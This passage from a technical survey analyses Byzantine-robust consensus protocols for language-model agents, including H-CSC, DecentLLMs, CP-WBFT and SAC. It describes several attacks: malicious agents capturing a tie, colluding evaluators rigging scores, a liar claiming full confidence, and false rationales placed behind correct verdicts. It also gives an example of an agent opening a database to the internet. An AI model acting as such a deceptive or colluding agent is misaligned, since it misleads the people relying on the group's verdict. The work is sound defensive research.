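Such routines slow the model down. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the slowdown was 61.5 per cent with the lab's version and averaged about 34 per cent with a version in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so a reply can be repeatable even when the temperature is above zero.

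The classical method becomes usable again when inference is deterministic. If seven machines run the same model with the same software, prompt and seed, all honest ones should produce the same string, so a client can count matching replies as in PBFT. Participants can also check external validity by rerunning the model to confirm that it produces the proposed text. They should fix the seed before anyone sees the results, because otherwise a Byzantine primary could try thousands of seeds and propose whichever output suits the attacker best.

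Running identical, deterministic copies of one model protects against a hijacked machine, but not against a mistake by the model, because all honest copies would repeat it. Developers who want a range of opinions use different models, prompts or evidence, and then even deterministic agents write different sentences.

Methods that compare embeddings also depend on repeatable arithmetic. Xu and Ounis prove that honest agents compute the same digest from a set of answers, but their proofs assume that the embedding model is deterministic. A difference in the last decimal place of a vector can change a digest.

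### Honest mistakes and dishonest truths

Unlike a healthy copy of a database, an honest language-model agent can give a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues therefore use "Byzantine" more broadly than the classical theory does, to cover both "faulty" agents, which follow the protocol but answer incorrectly, and "adversarial" agents, which break it. Other agents cannot tell from an agent's messages which of the two it is.

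The wider definition can raise f, the number of faulty agents. Some of Lee and colleagues' experiments use seven agents, one an adversary and two running weaker models. The classical definition gives f = 1 for this group, and theirs gives f = 3. Seven agents are enough for ordinary consensus without signatures when f = 1 but too few when f = 3. The number of faults also depends on the question, since a weak model may answer an easy question correctly and every model in the group may get a hard one wrong. Lee and colleagues call a faulty agent in their system a temporary Byzantine agent because it can recover after reading better answers.

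Their definition assumes that every question has a known type of answer and exactly one correct value, as in a mathematics problem. It is harder to apply to the checkout service, where A's answer is true but does not mention the bug. Whether A is faulty depends on how complete an explanation has to be, which the protocol does not define.

A Byzantine agent can also give the right answer for bad reasons. Many systems ask agents for a verdict (a short label) and a rationale (free text that justifies the verdict). Suppose the verdict is "database connections" and X adds the rationale "The security scanner held all the connections open." X's verdict matches A's and B's, so a vote on verdicts counts it as support. An engineer who reads the rationale may switch off the scanner and leave the faulty release running. Xu and Ounis note that two groups can reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons,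 and a certificate that covers only the verdict would be identical in both cases.

### Agreement is not truth

In classical replication, strong validity is enough to make a result correct, because every honest copy computes the right output. Among language-model agents, it guarantees only that at least one honest agent gave the chosen answer, which may be wrong.

That agent may even belong to a minority. Xu and Ounis found this weakness in their own protocol. Of eight honest agents judging whether some evidence supported a claim, five voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". Two Byzantine agents voted "support", which produced a tie, and the published tie-breaking rule gave "support" as the result. The protocol therefore issued a valid certificate for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Strong validity held, because three honest agents had voted for that verdict. Differential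 validity with δ = 2f = 4 also held, because "insufficient" had only two more honest votes than "support". Xu and Ounis now require a lead of at least one vote, which prevents this attack.

Honest agents can also be unanimous and wrong. Suppose the checkout failed because a slow disk made requests hold their database connections longer, until none were left. If all seven agents saw only a chart of open connections, they might all blame the new release because it went live that day. They could then sign the same wrong sentence while satisfying every classical condition.

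Agreement is still some evidence of truth. Kuhn and colleagues measured how much by drawing several answers to each question from OPT, an open model released in 2022. They grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of all answers in group c. In one of their examples, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Combining the two that mean Paris gives 0.33, which correctly shows that the model is fairly sure.

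Lower entropy means more agreement, and it tended to accompany correct answers. If one correctly answered trivia question and one incorrectly answered one were picked at random, the correctly answered question had the lower entropy about 83 per cent of the time. For questions about a given passage, the figure was 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, all its answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero, just as it is when the model is always right.

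## How can free-text answers be made countable and certified?

The seven agents that explained the checkout failure wrote six different sentences, so no sentence could get five signatures if each agent signed only its own answer. But if all honest agents run the same program on the same list of answers, they get the same result and can all sign that instead. The program needs something it can count, so the agents can fill in a form, the program can group answers that mean the same thing, or the agents can vote on a text that one of them wrote.

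### Filling in a form

Suppose the shop asks which component failed and which event triggered the failure, with a fixed list of options for each. Agents may leave a field blank.

| Agent | Component | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | database | (blank) |
| B | database | (blank) |
| C | database | new release |
| D | (blank) | new release |
| E | (blank) | new release |
| X, Y | certificate | expiry date |

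"Database" and "new release" have three supporters each. At most two agents are Byzantine, so at least one honest agent chose each option. All five honest agents can therefore sign the form "database, new release", which combines partial explanations into a full one, although only C filled it in that way.

Counting each field separately can also produce contradictory results, even if every agent is honest. Suppose three agents answer whether the release has a bug, whether the checkout uses the buggy code, and whether to withdraw the release. The release should be withdrawn if and only if the first two answers are yes. The first agent answers yes, yes, yes. The second answers yes, no, no, and the third answers no, yes, no. Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are yes, yes, no, which breaks the rule. The shop can avoid this by asking only the first two questions and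 having code compute the third answer from the majority answers.

A form can record only the answers its designer foresaw. If a slow disk caused the failure and "disk" is not on the list, no agent can report it. But short answers are much easier to compare. Xu and colleagues found that honest agents' short answers were often almost identical strings, which a program can count without a model of meaning.

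### Grouping answers by meaning

Mutual entailment, the test that Kuhn and colleagues use for semantic entropy, groups A with B and D with E, and leaves C alone. No group has three members, so a program that requires three supporters reports no result. C's answer is the most complete, so the other answers don't entail it, and it doesn't count as support for any of them.

One-way entailment can put A, B and C in one group, which has enough supporters. The program must then choose a sentence to publish. If it publishes C's, A and B appear to back a claim about the new release that neither made. X can exploit this by joining A's group with "The security scanner held connections open until the database had none left", which entails A's answer. As with signing a proposal, the safe choice is a sentence that all the others entail, which here is A's, the least specific.

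None of the answers that Kuhn and colleagues grouped came from an attacker, but in a vote, attackers can write answers to fit a group. The agents also need identical groups before they can sign them, so they must agree in advance on the entailment model, its software and the order of comparison.

### Voting on one agent's text

If one agent acts as leader and proposes a text, the wording is fixed and the others only have to vote yes or no. BlockAgents (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language-model agents and records the outcome on a blockchain. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) describes BlockAgents' consensus mechanism, Proof-of-Thought, as designed specifically for systems of several language models. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), a fixed leader in BlockAgents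 coordinates several rounds of debate, and a majority of evaluator agents decides. The fixed leader is an obvious target for attackers, and Lee and colleagues also criticise leader-based coordination as easy to manipulate.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, report that BlockAgents keeps the effect of poisoning attacks on accuracy below 3 per cent and the success rate of backdoor attacks below 5 per cent. These second-hand figures need some caution, because Luo, Sun and colleagues describe BlockAgents as protection for training, whereas the title of the BlockAgents paper refers to coordination among agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, also lists AgentChain (2026), a question-answering system from a team that includes three BlockAgents authors.

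Luo and colleagues designed a protocol for models of unequal quality. The agent that receives the user's question becomes the leader, and the others are followers.

1. The leader sends the question and its own answer to the followers.
2. Each follower writes an answer too. It votes 0 if it judges its own answer better than the leader's, and 1 otherwise.
3. If the votes for 1, including the leader's own, carry more than two thirds of the total weight, the leader combines them into a threshold signature.
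4. The followers check this signature and confirm. Once the confirmations also carry two thirds of the weight, the leader adds the answer's hash and the time to its chain.

The leader i gives agent j the weight

W_ij = α · Q_ij / (Q_i1 + … + Q_in) + β · T_ij / (T_i1 + … + T_in),

where Q_ij is its score for the quality of j's answers and T_ij its trust in j. The settings α and β add up to 1, and so do the n weights.

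In the checkout case, equal weights would give each agent 1/7 of the vote. If C leads, and A, B, D and E find its answer at least as good as their own, the answer passes with 5/7, or 0.71. If X leads, it needs three honest votes besides its own and Y's. It could get them by writing well, because followers compare the quality of the leader's answer with their own but don't separately check whether it is true.

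With unequal weights, the outcome depends on the share of the weight that Byzantine agents hold. Suppose X and Y have answered well for months and now hold 0.25 each, while the five honest agents hold 0.1 each. The honest agents cannot pass anything without X or Y, and X needs only two honest votes. A Byzantine leader could also raise its accomplices' weights, since the leader sets them. The safety proof by Luo and colleagues assumes that f Byzantine agents hold a share f/n of the weight, which is true when all weights are equal but not in general.

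Luo and colleagues used ten models in their simulations, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Fifteen volunteers provided the quality scores by rating the models on five kinds of task. The researchers drew trust values from assumed normal distributions rather than measuring them. They then calculated how often approvals would pass two thirds if each follower approved with probability p. At p = 0.9, all the protocols they compared succeeded over 98 per cent of the time, and the weighted one improved on the others by about 1.2 per cent.

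They call this success rate "consensus security", but it only measures how often the leader's answer wins. If the leader is Byzantine, a high rate is a failure. Their approximate formula for it is

P = 1 − Φ((2/3 − p) / √(npσ² + p(1 − p)/n)),

where σ² is the variance of the weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When p is above 2/3, a larger variance lowers P. Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that more unequal trust raised the success rate, so the simulation must contain something that the formula leaves out.

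They also tested real answers by having four models write instructions for avoiding 20 road accidents and vote on one another's proposals. The volunteers gave the chosen instructions an average of 92.25 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. They mention no malicious model in this test. Choosing the best of several answers could account for most of the gain. If four independent scores vary around 87 with a standard deviation of 4.5, the highest averages about 91.6.

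### Voting on an action

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), the vote is on a proposed action instead of an explanation. In one example, an agent has to fix a database connection timeout and decides to open the database to the whole internet. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so PBFT would copy it to every replica.

In one system, an agent writes its proposal as a contract that lists the exact changes and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. As evidence, it attaches a signed record of what it observed and which tools it used. Several validators then approve or reject the contract. These are language-model agents with read-only access and different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each validator signs its vote together with hashes of the contract and the evidence and a counter for the current state of the system,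 so nobody can reuse an approval for another contract, or for the same contract once the system has changed.

The required support depends on a risk score,

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), with R₀ = max(B·P, γI, λD).

Here B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege needed, I how irreversible the change is, D how sensitive the data are, and U how incomplete or stale the evidence is. These scores and the settings γ, λ and η all range from 0 to 1.

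As an invented example, suppose an agent wants to withdraw the shop's new release, and let γ = λ = 1 and η = 0.5. With B = 0.4, P = 0.5 and I = D = 0.1, the basic risk R₀ is 0.2. If the evidence is stale, with U = 0.6, the score rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Deleting the only backups would have the maximum risk whatever the other scores, because I would be 1.

Each approval counts as w·c, where w is the validator's weight and c reflects how reliable its past judgements were. The sum must reach a threshold that rises with R. Validators in critical roles can also veto a change. A separate program, the execution gate, checks the signatures and the sum before carrying out the change. It also repeats the selection of validators, so a dishonest aggregator cannot choose validators that favour it.

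He and Yu prove that no change can bypass this procedure if the gate and its keys are secure. They don't claim that every approved change is safe, since validators can make mistakes or be misled by malicious text in a log. They tested a prototype on 500 scenarios modelled on real infrastructure. On the held-out cases, a single validator approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes and the quorum approved 0.3 per cent. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, which are presumably the hardest to judge. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

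### Certifying a verdict together with its reasons

A certificate for a verdict does not record why the agents chose it. Xu and colleagues tried to certify the reasons as well, with a protocol called Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment (H-CSC). In their main test, ten agents running GPT-4o mini judged whether evidence supported a climate claim. Two of the ten were Byzantine, so f = 2 and 2f + 1 = 5.

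1. Each agent submits a form with a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient"), a confidence level, the evidence it cites, a rationale and the claim. Reliable broadcast delivers these proposals to everyone.
2. The program groups the proposals by verdict and takes the largest group. A fixed order settles ties: "support" first, then "refute", then "insufficient". If the group has fewer than five members, the round ends without a result.
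3. The program computes an embedding of each proposal in the group and links any two whose vectors are at most 0.65 radians, or 37 degrees, apart. The largest linked set is the core. It must have at least five members, one of which is within 37 degrees of all the others.
4. The program takes the geometric median of the core's vectors, rescales it to length 1 and rounds it to a grid. It then hashes the rounded vector with the verdict, the round number and the protocol's settings to produce a digest.
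5. Five members of the core sign the digest.

If the third step finds no suitable core, the group can still certify only the verdict. The table shows how often each of the three possible outcomes occurred over 50 claims. The Byzantine agents read the honest proposals before writing their own in "informed" rounds, but not in "blind" rounds.

| Outcome | Condition | What the signatures cover | Blind rounds | Informed rounds |
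|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic commit | a core of at least five | verdict and rounded median | 37 | 36 |
| Verdict commit | no such core, but at least five votes and a lead of at least one | verdict and vote counts | 8 | 10 |
| Abort | anything else | nothing | 5 | 4 |

Xu and colleagues simulated the signatures, and their code skipped the part of the third step that checks whether one member is close to all the others. In 5 of the 73 semantic commits, the core was connected only through a chain of neighbours, much as a chain of entailments can join two answers that do not match. When Xu and colleagues recomputed the embeddings in a second software environment, some coordinates differed by up to 0.00000036. Rounding usually removes a difference that small, but a coordinate near the boundary between two grid values can round either way and change the whole digest.

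### Certificates that share no signer

In PBFT, two conflicting certificates cannot both exist because their quorums share an honest member. In H-CSC with ten agents, two sets of five signers need not share anyone, so Xu and colleagues prove agreement differently. If all honest agents hold the same list of proposals, they compute the same digest and sign only that one. Every certificate includes at least three honest signatures, so it must be for that digest.

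The proof covers only rounds in which all honest agents hold the same list. Reliable broadcast stops them from accepting different proposals from one sender, but it gives them no rule for when to stop waiting for more proposals. Suppose four honest agents vote "support" and four vote "refute", while X votes "support" and Y votes "refute". X's proposal has not yet reached the four honest refuters, and Y's has not yet reached the four honest supporters. The supporters count five votes to four for "support", and the refuters count five to four for "refute". If both sides act on these counts, X can complete one certificate and Y a contradictory one.

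Deciding which proposals to count is a consensus problem, so H-CSC needs either an underlying consensus protocol or a trusted aggregator to set the list. Requiring the classical quorum of seven signatures would also prevent the conflict, but fewer rounds would produce a certificate.

### How two agents captured a tie

H-CSC once certified a minority verdict even though every step was followed as written. The honest votes split five to three against "support", and two Byzantine votes turned this into a tie. "Support" won the tie because it comes first in the fixed order, and it had exactly the five votes it needed. Its five proposals, two of them Byzantine, were similar enough to form a core, so the program produced a semantic commit.

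The program checked the lead only before a verdict commit, and this round never reached one. The attack needed only two Byzantine agents, whereas winning the vote outright would have taken a third. It worked because the tie-breaking order was public and fixed.

The repair is four lines of code that apply the same minimum lead to both kinds of commit. Xu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of different minimums on the same 50 claims.

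| Minimum lead for a semantic commit | Certificates, blind rounds | Certificates, informed rounds | Certificates against the honest agents' top verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original) | 45 | 46 | 1 |
| 1 vote | 44 | 46 | 0 |
| 2 votes | 43 | 42 | 0 |
| 3 votes | 36 | 32 | 0 |

They recommend a minimum lead of one vote, which loses only the bad certificate. This blocks the attack they found but does not guarantee the right verdict. If the honest agents split four for "insufficient", three for "support" and one for "refute", two Byzantine votes put "support" ahead by five to four. Only a lead of more than f votes, here at least three, is always safe, because taking away two false votes can't erase it. Requiring that lead loses 9 certificates in the blind rounds and 14 in the informed ones.

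### Why certifying reasons does not certify more rounds

A core with more than (n + f)/2 members, here at least seven, also guarantees the verdict, because more than half of the honest agents must then hold it. Xu and colleagues prove in their containment lemma that this condition never holds when the lead is too small, so checking it certifies no additional rounds.

Let K be the number of agents in the core, with K > (n + f)/2. They all hold the same verdict, so it has at least K votes. At most n − K votes remain for all other verdicts together, so the lead is at least

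K − (n − K) = 2K − n > (n + f) − n = f.

With ten agents and a core of seven, the other verdicts share at most three votes, and the lead is at least four.

A simpler protocol than H-CSC certifies only the verdict, and only when the lead is more than f. To give the same guarantee, H-CSC may issue a certificate if either the lead is more than f or the core has more than (n + f)/2 members. By the lemma, every round that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the two protocols certify exactly the same rounds. In the tests, both certified the same 36 of 50 blind rounds (0.72) and the same 32 of 50 informed rounds (0.64).

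At this level of guarantee, no larger experiment can find a difference between the two approaches. Under the original, weaker conditions, they differed in one of the 100 rounds, the captured tie. Requiring a core of seven also reduces the number of semantic commits from 37 to 17 in the blind rounds and from 36 to 14 in the informed ones.

Agreement on reasons did not make the verdicts more accurate in this test either. In the blind rounds, 10 of the 37 semantic commits differed from the dataset's label, compared with 1 of the 8 verdict commits. Eight verdict commits are too few for a fair comparison, and H-CSC tends to use them for different kinds of claims. Even the honest agents' most common verdict differed from the label on 14 of the 50 claims.

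### What an auditor can learn from the record

The one possible advantage the lemma leaves is that the certificate records something about the reasons. This adds nothing if an auditor can still read all the signed proposals, because the auditor can recompute the median from them. But a company may eventually have to delete the texts, for instance because they contain personal data. The auditor then has only the signed record and someone's later account of what the agents concluded.

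Xu and colleagues tested whether the record can expose a false account. For each of the 50 claims, they computed a median from the honest agents that held the most common verdict. They then had GPT-4o mini write 150 faithful accounts and 200 altered ones. The altered accounts all kept the verdict and the cited evidence, but half exaggerated or narrowed the conclusion and half replaced the reasoning.

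The auditor embeds each account and measures its distance from the stored vector. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered account is farther from the stored vector than a randomly chosen faithful one (0.5 is chance).

| What the record contains | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rounded median of the embeddings | 0.741 |
| MinHash, a compact fingerprint of the words most agents used | 0.642 |
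| Cryptographic hash of the agents' texts | 0.500 |
| Verdict only | 0.500 |

A cryptographic hash can confirm an exact copy but cannot distinguish a fair paraphrase from a distortion. The auditor therefore needs the rounded vector itself, and the signed digest proves that nobody has replaced it. MinHash produces exactly the same fingerprint from the same words on every computer, but it detects less.

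Even the best record gives weak evidence. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of faithful accounts, the vector exposes only 21 per cent of the altered ones. It detects replaced reasoning (AUROC 0.770) better than changes of scope (0.617). In the checkout case, an auditor would have a fair chance of noticing that a story about a security scanner had replaced the one about the faulty release, but would probably miss a change from "the new release leaked connections under heavy load" to "the new release always leaked connections".

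## Can agents protect the result by scoring one another's answers?

A program that counts free-text answers as votes needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. It doesn't need one if agents score every answer and the group adopts the one with the highest score. In the checkout case, C's sentence about leaked connections can then win even though no other agent wrote it. But the scores also come from language models, some of which may be Byzantine, and the honest ones can misjudge an answer.

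### Workers who answer and evaluators who score

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park present DecentLLMs, a response to two faults of protocols in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it.

- Byzantine leaders cause delay. Each failed proposal costs a full round of model calls, and several bad leaders may come in a row.
- Mediocre answers can win. Suppose seven agents have answers of different quality, the leader's is the fourth best, and each agent approves any answer at least as good as its own. The leader and the three agents with worse answers then form a majority, and the three better answers never come to a vote.

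DecentLLMs has no leader. It divides the agents into workers and evaluators.

1. The user sends the question to all workers, who answer in parallel without consulting one another.
2. Each worker passes its answer to the evaluators by reliable broadcast, so it cannot give them different versions.
3. Each evaluator gives every answer five marks from 0 to 20. They cover contradicted facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context, and faulty logic, with 20 as the best mark.
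4. The evaluators broadcast their marks. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median of the evaluators' five-mark vectors, which gives the answer a score out of 100.
5. Every evaluator sends the user the answer with the highest score. A hash settles ties.

Jo and Park assume that messages arrive within a known time, that agents sign them, and that most workers and most evaluators are honest. Byzantine agents may otherwise do anything, including equivocating and colluding. An honest majority is enough because signed broadcast on a synchronous network works with any number of Byzantine agents. All honest evaluators therefore have the same scores and choose the same winner, so the user can accept the result that most evaluators return. The time limit must be long enough for the slowest honest model, because late answers count as missing.

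### How far can the evaluators be trusted?

Jo and Park publish the marks for one question, which ten workers answered and nine evaluators scored. Worker 9 and one evaluator were Byzantine, and that evaluator gave worker 9 full marks and every other worker zero. The table shows five of the ten answers.

| Worker | Answer | Totals from the eight honest evaluators | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | correct | 66 to 100 | 88.2 |
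| 8 | wrong | 49 to 100 | 83.0 |
| 3 | correct | 19 to 100 | 55.6 |
| 5 | wrong | 17 to 94 | 42.0 |
| 9 (Byzantine) | wrong | 0 to 39 | 28.5 |

A correct answer won, but a wrong one came within about five points of it, and worker 3's answer, which was also correct, scored far lower. Jo and Park acknowledge that the evaluators' scores are unreliable.

Disagreement among honest evaluators also weakens the guarantee of the geometric median, because its error bound, 2r(n − f)/(n − 2f), grows with r, the radius within which all honest vectors lie. For worker 5's answer, two honest evaluators each gave five marks, with totals of 17 and 94. Their vectors are at least 34 apart, so r is at least 17. With six liars among fifteen evaluators, the bound is 6r, or more than 100. The lowest and highest possible vectors are only 45 apart, so the bound does not exclude any possible result.

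Jo and Park tested this case by adding colluding evaluators to the eight honest ones. An honest worker's answer still won with up to six colluders, but worker 9's answer won with seven, even though the colluders were still a minority of the fifteen evaluators. On the published marks, an ordinary median of each answer's total would still have ranked worker 7's answer above worker 9's. Seven zeros from the colluders reduce worker 7's median to its lowest honest total, 66, and seven full marks raise worker 9's to its highest honest total, 39. The geometric median is probably weaker here because it works on all five marks at once. The colluders' seven identical vectors pull it in the same direction, while the honest evaluators' vectors pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel out.

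Other projects apply similar rules to panels of judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the geometric median, arguing that judge models fail more like Byzantine participants than like noisy instruments. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) uses medians and trimmed means to guard against evaluators that manipulate their scores.

Robust averaging protects against bad evaluators, but a bad worker can also try to fool the honest evaluators. The DecentLLMs experiments barely tested this. The simulated bad workers ran ordinary models, and a program then inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random. Jo and Park note that these answers showed clear signs of malicious content, which kept their scores low. None of the workers argued persuasively for a false answer or addressed hidden instructions to the evaluators.

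On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park give 64 for a leader who needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one who needs a majority, but they ran neither protocol. They assumed that the leader always held the worst answer that could still pass, which among nine workers is the fourth best under the two-thirds rule and the fifth best under the majority rule. A leader chosen at random would often do better. The evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, while the workers were open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Jo and Park do not report how many questions the evaluators would have answered correctly on their own.

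The comparison of delays also uses the worst case for the leader-based protocols, in which one Byzantine leader follows another. Their delay grew almost in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents, while the evaluators in DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds in every case.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a protocol called CP-WBFT that has no separate evaluators. Every agent i has a confidence C_i between 0 and 1 and adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer r that maximises

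(1/|A_r|) · Σ C_i, summed over the agents i in A_r,

where A_r is the set of agents that now support r. This is an average, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. A single agent with a confidence of 1.0 therefore beats six that agree on another answer with a confidence of 0.95.

Zheng and colleagues measure confidence in two ways. The prompt version asks each agent to state a number along with its answer. The hidden-state version looks inside the model. While a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long vector, called a hidden state. The program averages these vectors over the fragments of the answer, compresses the result to a vector h of 256 numbers, and computes

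C = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

It learns the weights w and b from earlier answers labelled right or wrong. In separate tests, the resulting classifiers labelled about 84 to 85 per cent of answers correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 93 to 95 per cent on XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are often harmless.

In the main experiment, six of the seven agents were what Zheng and colleagues call Byzantine. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after they ran the protocol, when every agent could receive messages from all the others.

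| Questions | Source of confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | prompt | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | hidden states | 14.3% | 100% |
| XSTest | prompt | 25.7% | 30.0% |
| XSTest | hidden states | 14.3% | 100% |

The hidden-state version also reached 100 per cent with 14 Byzantine agents out of 15. In the version of the paper published at the 2026 AAAI conference, Zheng and colleagues claim "superior performance" under "extreme Byzantine conditions".

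### Why reported tolerance can exceed one third

Classical consensus without signatures requires that fewer than a third of the agents be faulty, and even a trusted aggregator that counts votes needs an honest majority. Six faulty agents out of seven exceed both limits.

Suppose six agents answer 15 and one answers 12. If the six are Byzantine, the group should choose 12. If only the one is Byzantine, it should choose 15. The messages may be identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the messages can choose correctly in both. A protocol that succeeds with six faulty agents must therefore have information beyond the messages or face faulty agents that do less than the theory allows, and both are true of CP-WBFT.

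The other information comes from the labelled answers used to train the classifier. A classifier that recognises correct answers is a fallible test of validity, and if the test is good enough, one correct agent is sufficient, however many others are wrong. But the method requires a trusted party that can read the hidden states of every agent's model, because an attacker who runs its own model can report any vector it likes. In the prompt version, the agent reports its own weight.

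The "Byzantine" agents were also weaker models, not attackers. They tried to answer correctly and reported their confidence as asked. The prompt version used GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside the stronger GPT-4o mini, and the hidden-state version used Llama 3 alongside the stronger Llama 3.1. In the GSM8K test with prompts, an average of 4.9 of the seven agents were right before they communicated. Even if the one stronger agent was always right, the six "Byzantine" agents must have been right at least 65 per cent of the time on average.

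In the hidden-state tests, exactly one of the seven agents started with the correct answer on every network, because Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per task to separate the stronger model from the weaker one. The classifier had to recognise that one correct answer ten times. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70 per cent, and it is hard to say how the method would do on ordinary questions because the test questions were selected this way.

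A comparison with "traditional agents" in the same paper has a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues found that traditional agents fail once more than two or three of the seven are malicious, while language-model agents withstand six. But the researchers supplied the traditional agents' answers directly, so the malicious ones were always wrong, whereas the malicious language models often gave the right answer.

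### Letting each receiver do its own scoring

Lee and colleagues object that a Byzantine agent can lie about its confidence. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), no agent uses a score that another agent reports. Colluding scorers therefore have no direct effect, and Byzantine agents can influence others only through their answers.

Let r_i be agent i's current answer, s_ij the score between 0 and 1 that i gives to j's answer, and F the number of Byzantine neighbours that the protocol must tolerate. Each agent first answers the question alone, then repeats four steps for T rounds.

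1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores its own answer and each answer it has received. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently, compare the results, and reply with a single number.
3. It lists the neighbours that score below its own answer, L_i = {j : s_ij < s_ii}, and drops the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It asks its model for a new answer, given its current one and the remaining neighbours' answers with their scores. The prompt recommends answers with high scores but allows the agent to keep its own.

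An agent drops F neighbours if it scores its own answer as the best, and none if it scores its own as the worst. The filter is similar to the trimming used for numbers, but it removes answers only from the lowest-scoring end.

Lee and colleagues count n(1 + 2T) model calls, one per agent at the start and two per agent in each round. Seven agents and six rounds therefore need 91 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote. This count assumes that an agent scores all answers in a single call, but the scoring prompt in the paper's appendix contains only one answer, to be scored with a single number. If each score took a separate call, a fully connected group of seven would need 343 calls over the same six rounds.

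### What the filter guarantees

Lee and colleagues call an agent reliable if it follows the protocol and answers correctly. Their main property is that every answer left after filtering has a score at least as high as the lowest score the receiver gives any reliable agent. They derive this for (F + 1)-robust networks, while numerical trimming needs (2F + 1)-robustness, a stricter condition.

The property does not hold for every agent. Suppose an agent scores its own wrong answer 0.2, a liar's answer 0.3, and every reliable agent's answer 0.9. No neighbour scores below 0.2, so the agent drops nobody and keeps the liar's answer, even though it scores well below the worst reliable agent's 0.9. The proof fails in this case because it assumes the filter always removes the F lowest-scoring neighbours. Always removing them would restore the property for any agent with at most F Byzantine neighbours,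 but it would also discard good answers when there are few bad ones. In practice the flaw may do little harm, because the agent still sees the 0.9 answers with their scores and is prompted to prefer them.

The property holds for reliable agents, but it is a weak guarantee. A reliable agent's own answer is one of the reliable answers, so the lowest reliable score cannot be higher than the score the agent gives its own answer. A reliable agent that scores its own correct answer at 0.2 can keep a liar's answer scored at 0.3 without violating the property.

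The (F + 1)-robust network is also meant to keep the agents connected. After each agent has dropped up to F neighbours, at least one agent's answer can still reach everyone. That agent may be Byzantine, so this doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the reliable agents remain connected to one another. Take two reliable agents, A and B, and a Byzantine agent, X, all linked to each other. This network is 2-robust, so it meets the condition for F = 1. If A and B each give the other's answer the lowest score, they drop each other and hear only X. In the seven-agent networks that Lee and colleagues tested, with F = 3, a reliable agent could likewise drop its three reliable neighbours and keep three Byzantine ones.

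Both properties concern scores and links, and neither guarantees that a high-scoring answer is correct. A lying agent that writes convincingly can score 1.0 and survive every round. Lee and colleagues point out the opposite error, in which an overconfident agent gives correct answers low scores, drops them, and stays wrong.

### A liar that claims full confidence

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with the prompt version of CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents. Four agents used a strong model, two used a weaker one, and one was an adversary. The adversary replayed stored answers that a weak model had given to other questions. Under CP-WBFT, it also claimed a confidence of 1.0. The mathematics test used 100 problems from the MATH dataset, with GPT-4o mini as the strong model and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weak one. The commonsense test used 30 questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the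 weak one.

Agent accuracy is the average share of correct answers across all seven agents, including the adversary, and its change shows whether communication helped. Round-level accuracy is the share of questions on which the final majority vote of all seven agents is correct. The table gives the results for fully connected groups after six rounds.

| Measure | CP-WBFT, MATH | SAC, MATH | CP-WBFT, commonsense | SAC, commonsense |
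|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent accuracy | 52.7% | 53.7% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Final agent accuracy | 42.3% | 54.1% | 14.3% | 69.5% |
| Strong agents, before and after | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Weak agents, before and after | 23% → 49% | 26% → 34% | 72% → 17% | 77% → 80% |
| Round-level accuracy | 43.0% | 80.0% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

A single false report of 1.0 confidence severely degraded CP-WBFT's results, as its rule would suggest. The damage was smaller in mathematics, probably because agents switch answers only when another agent's confidence is strictly higher than their own, and some of the strong agents may also have reported 1.0.

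SAC limited the adversary's influence but did not make the strong agents more accurate. A GPT-4o mini agent would have been right 81 per cent of the time by ignoring the others, compared with 78 per cent after six rounds of discussion. The smaller open models did improve on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 68 to 72 per cent for Qwen3-4B agents and from 42 to 55 per cent for the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B agents.

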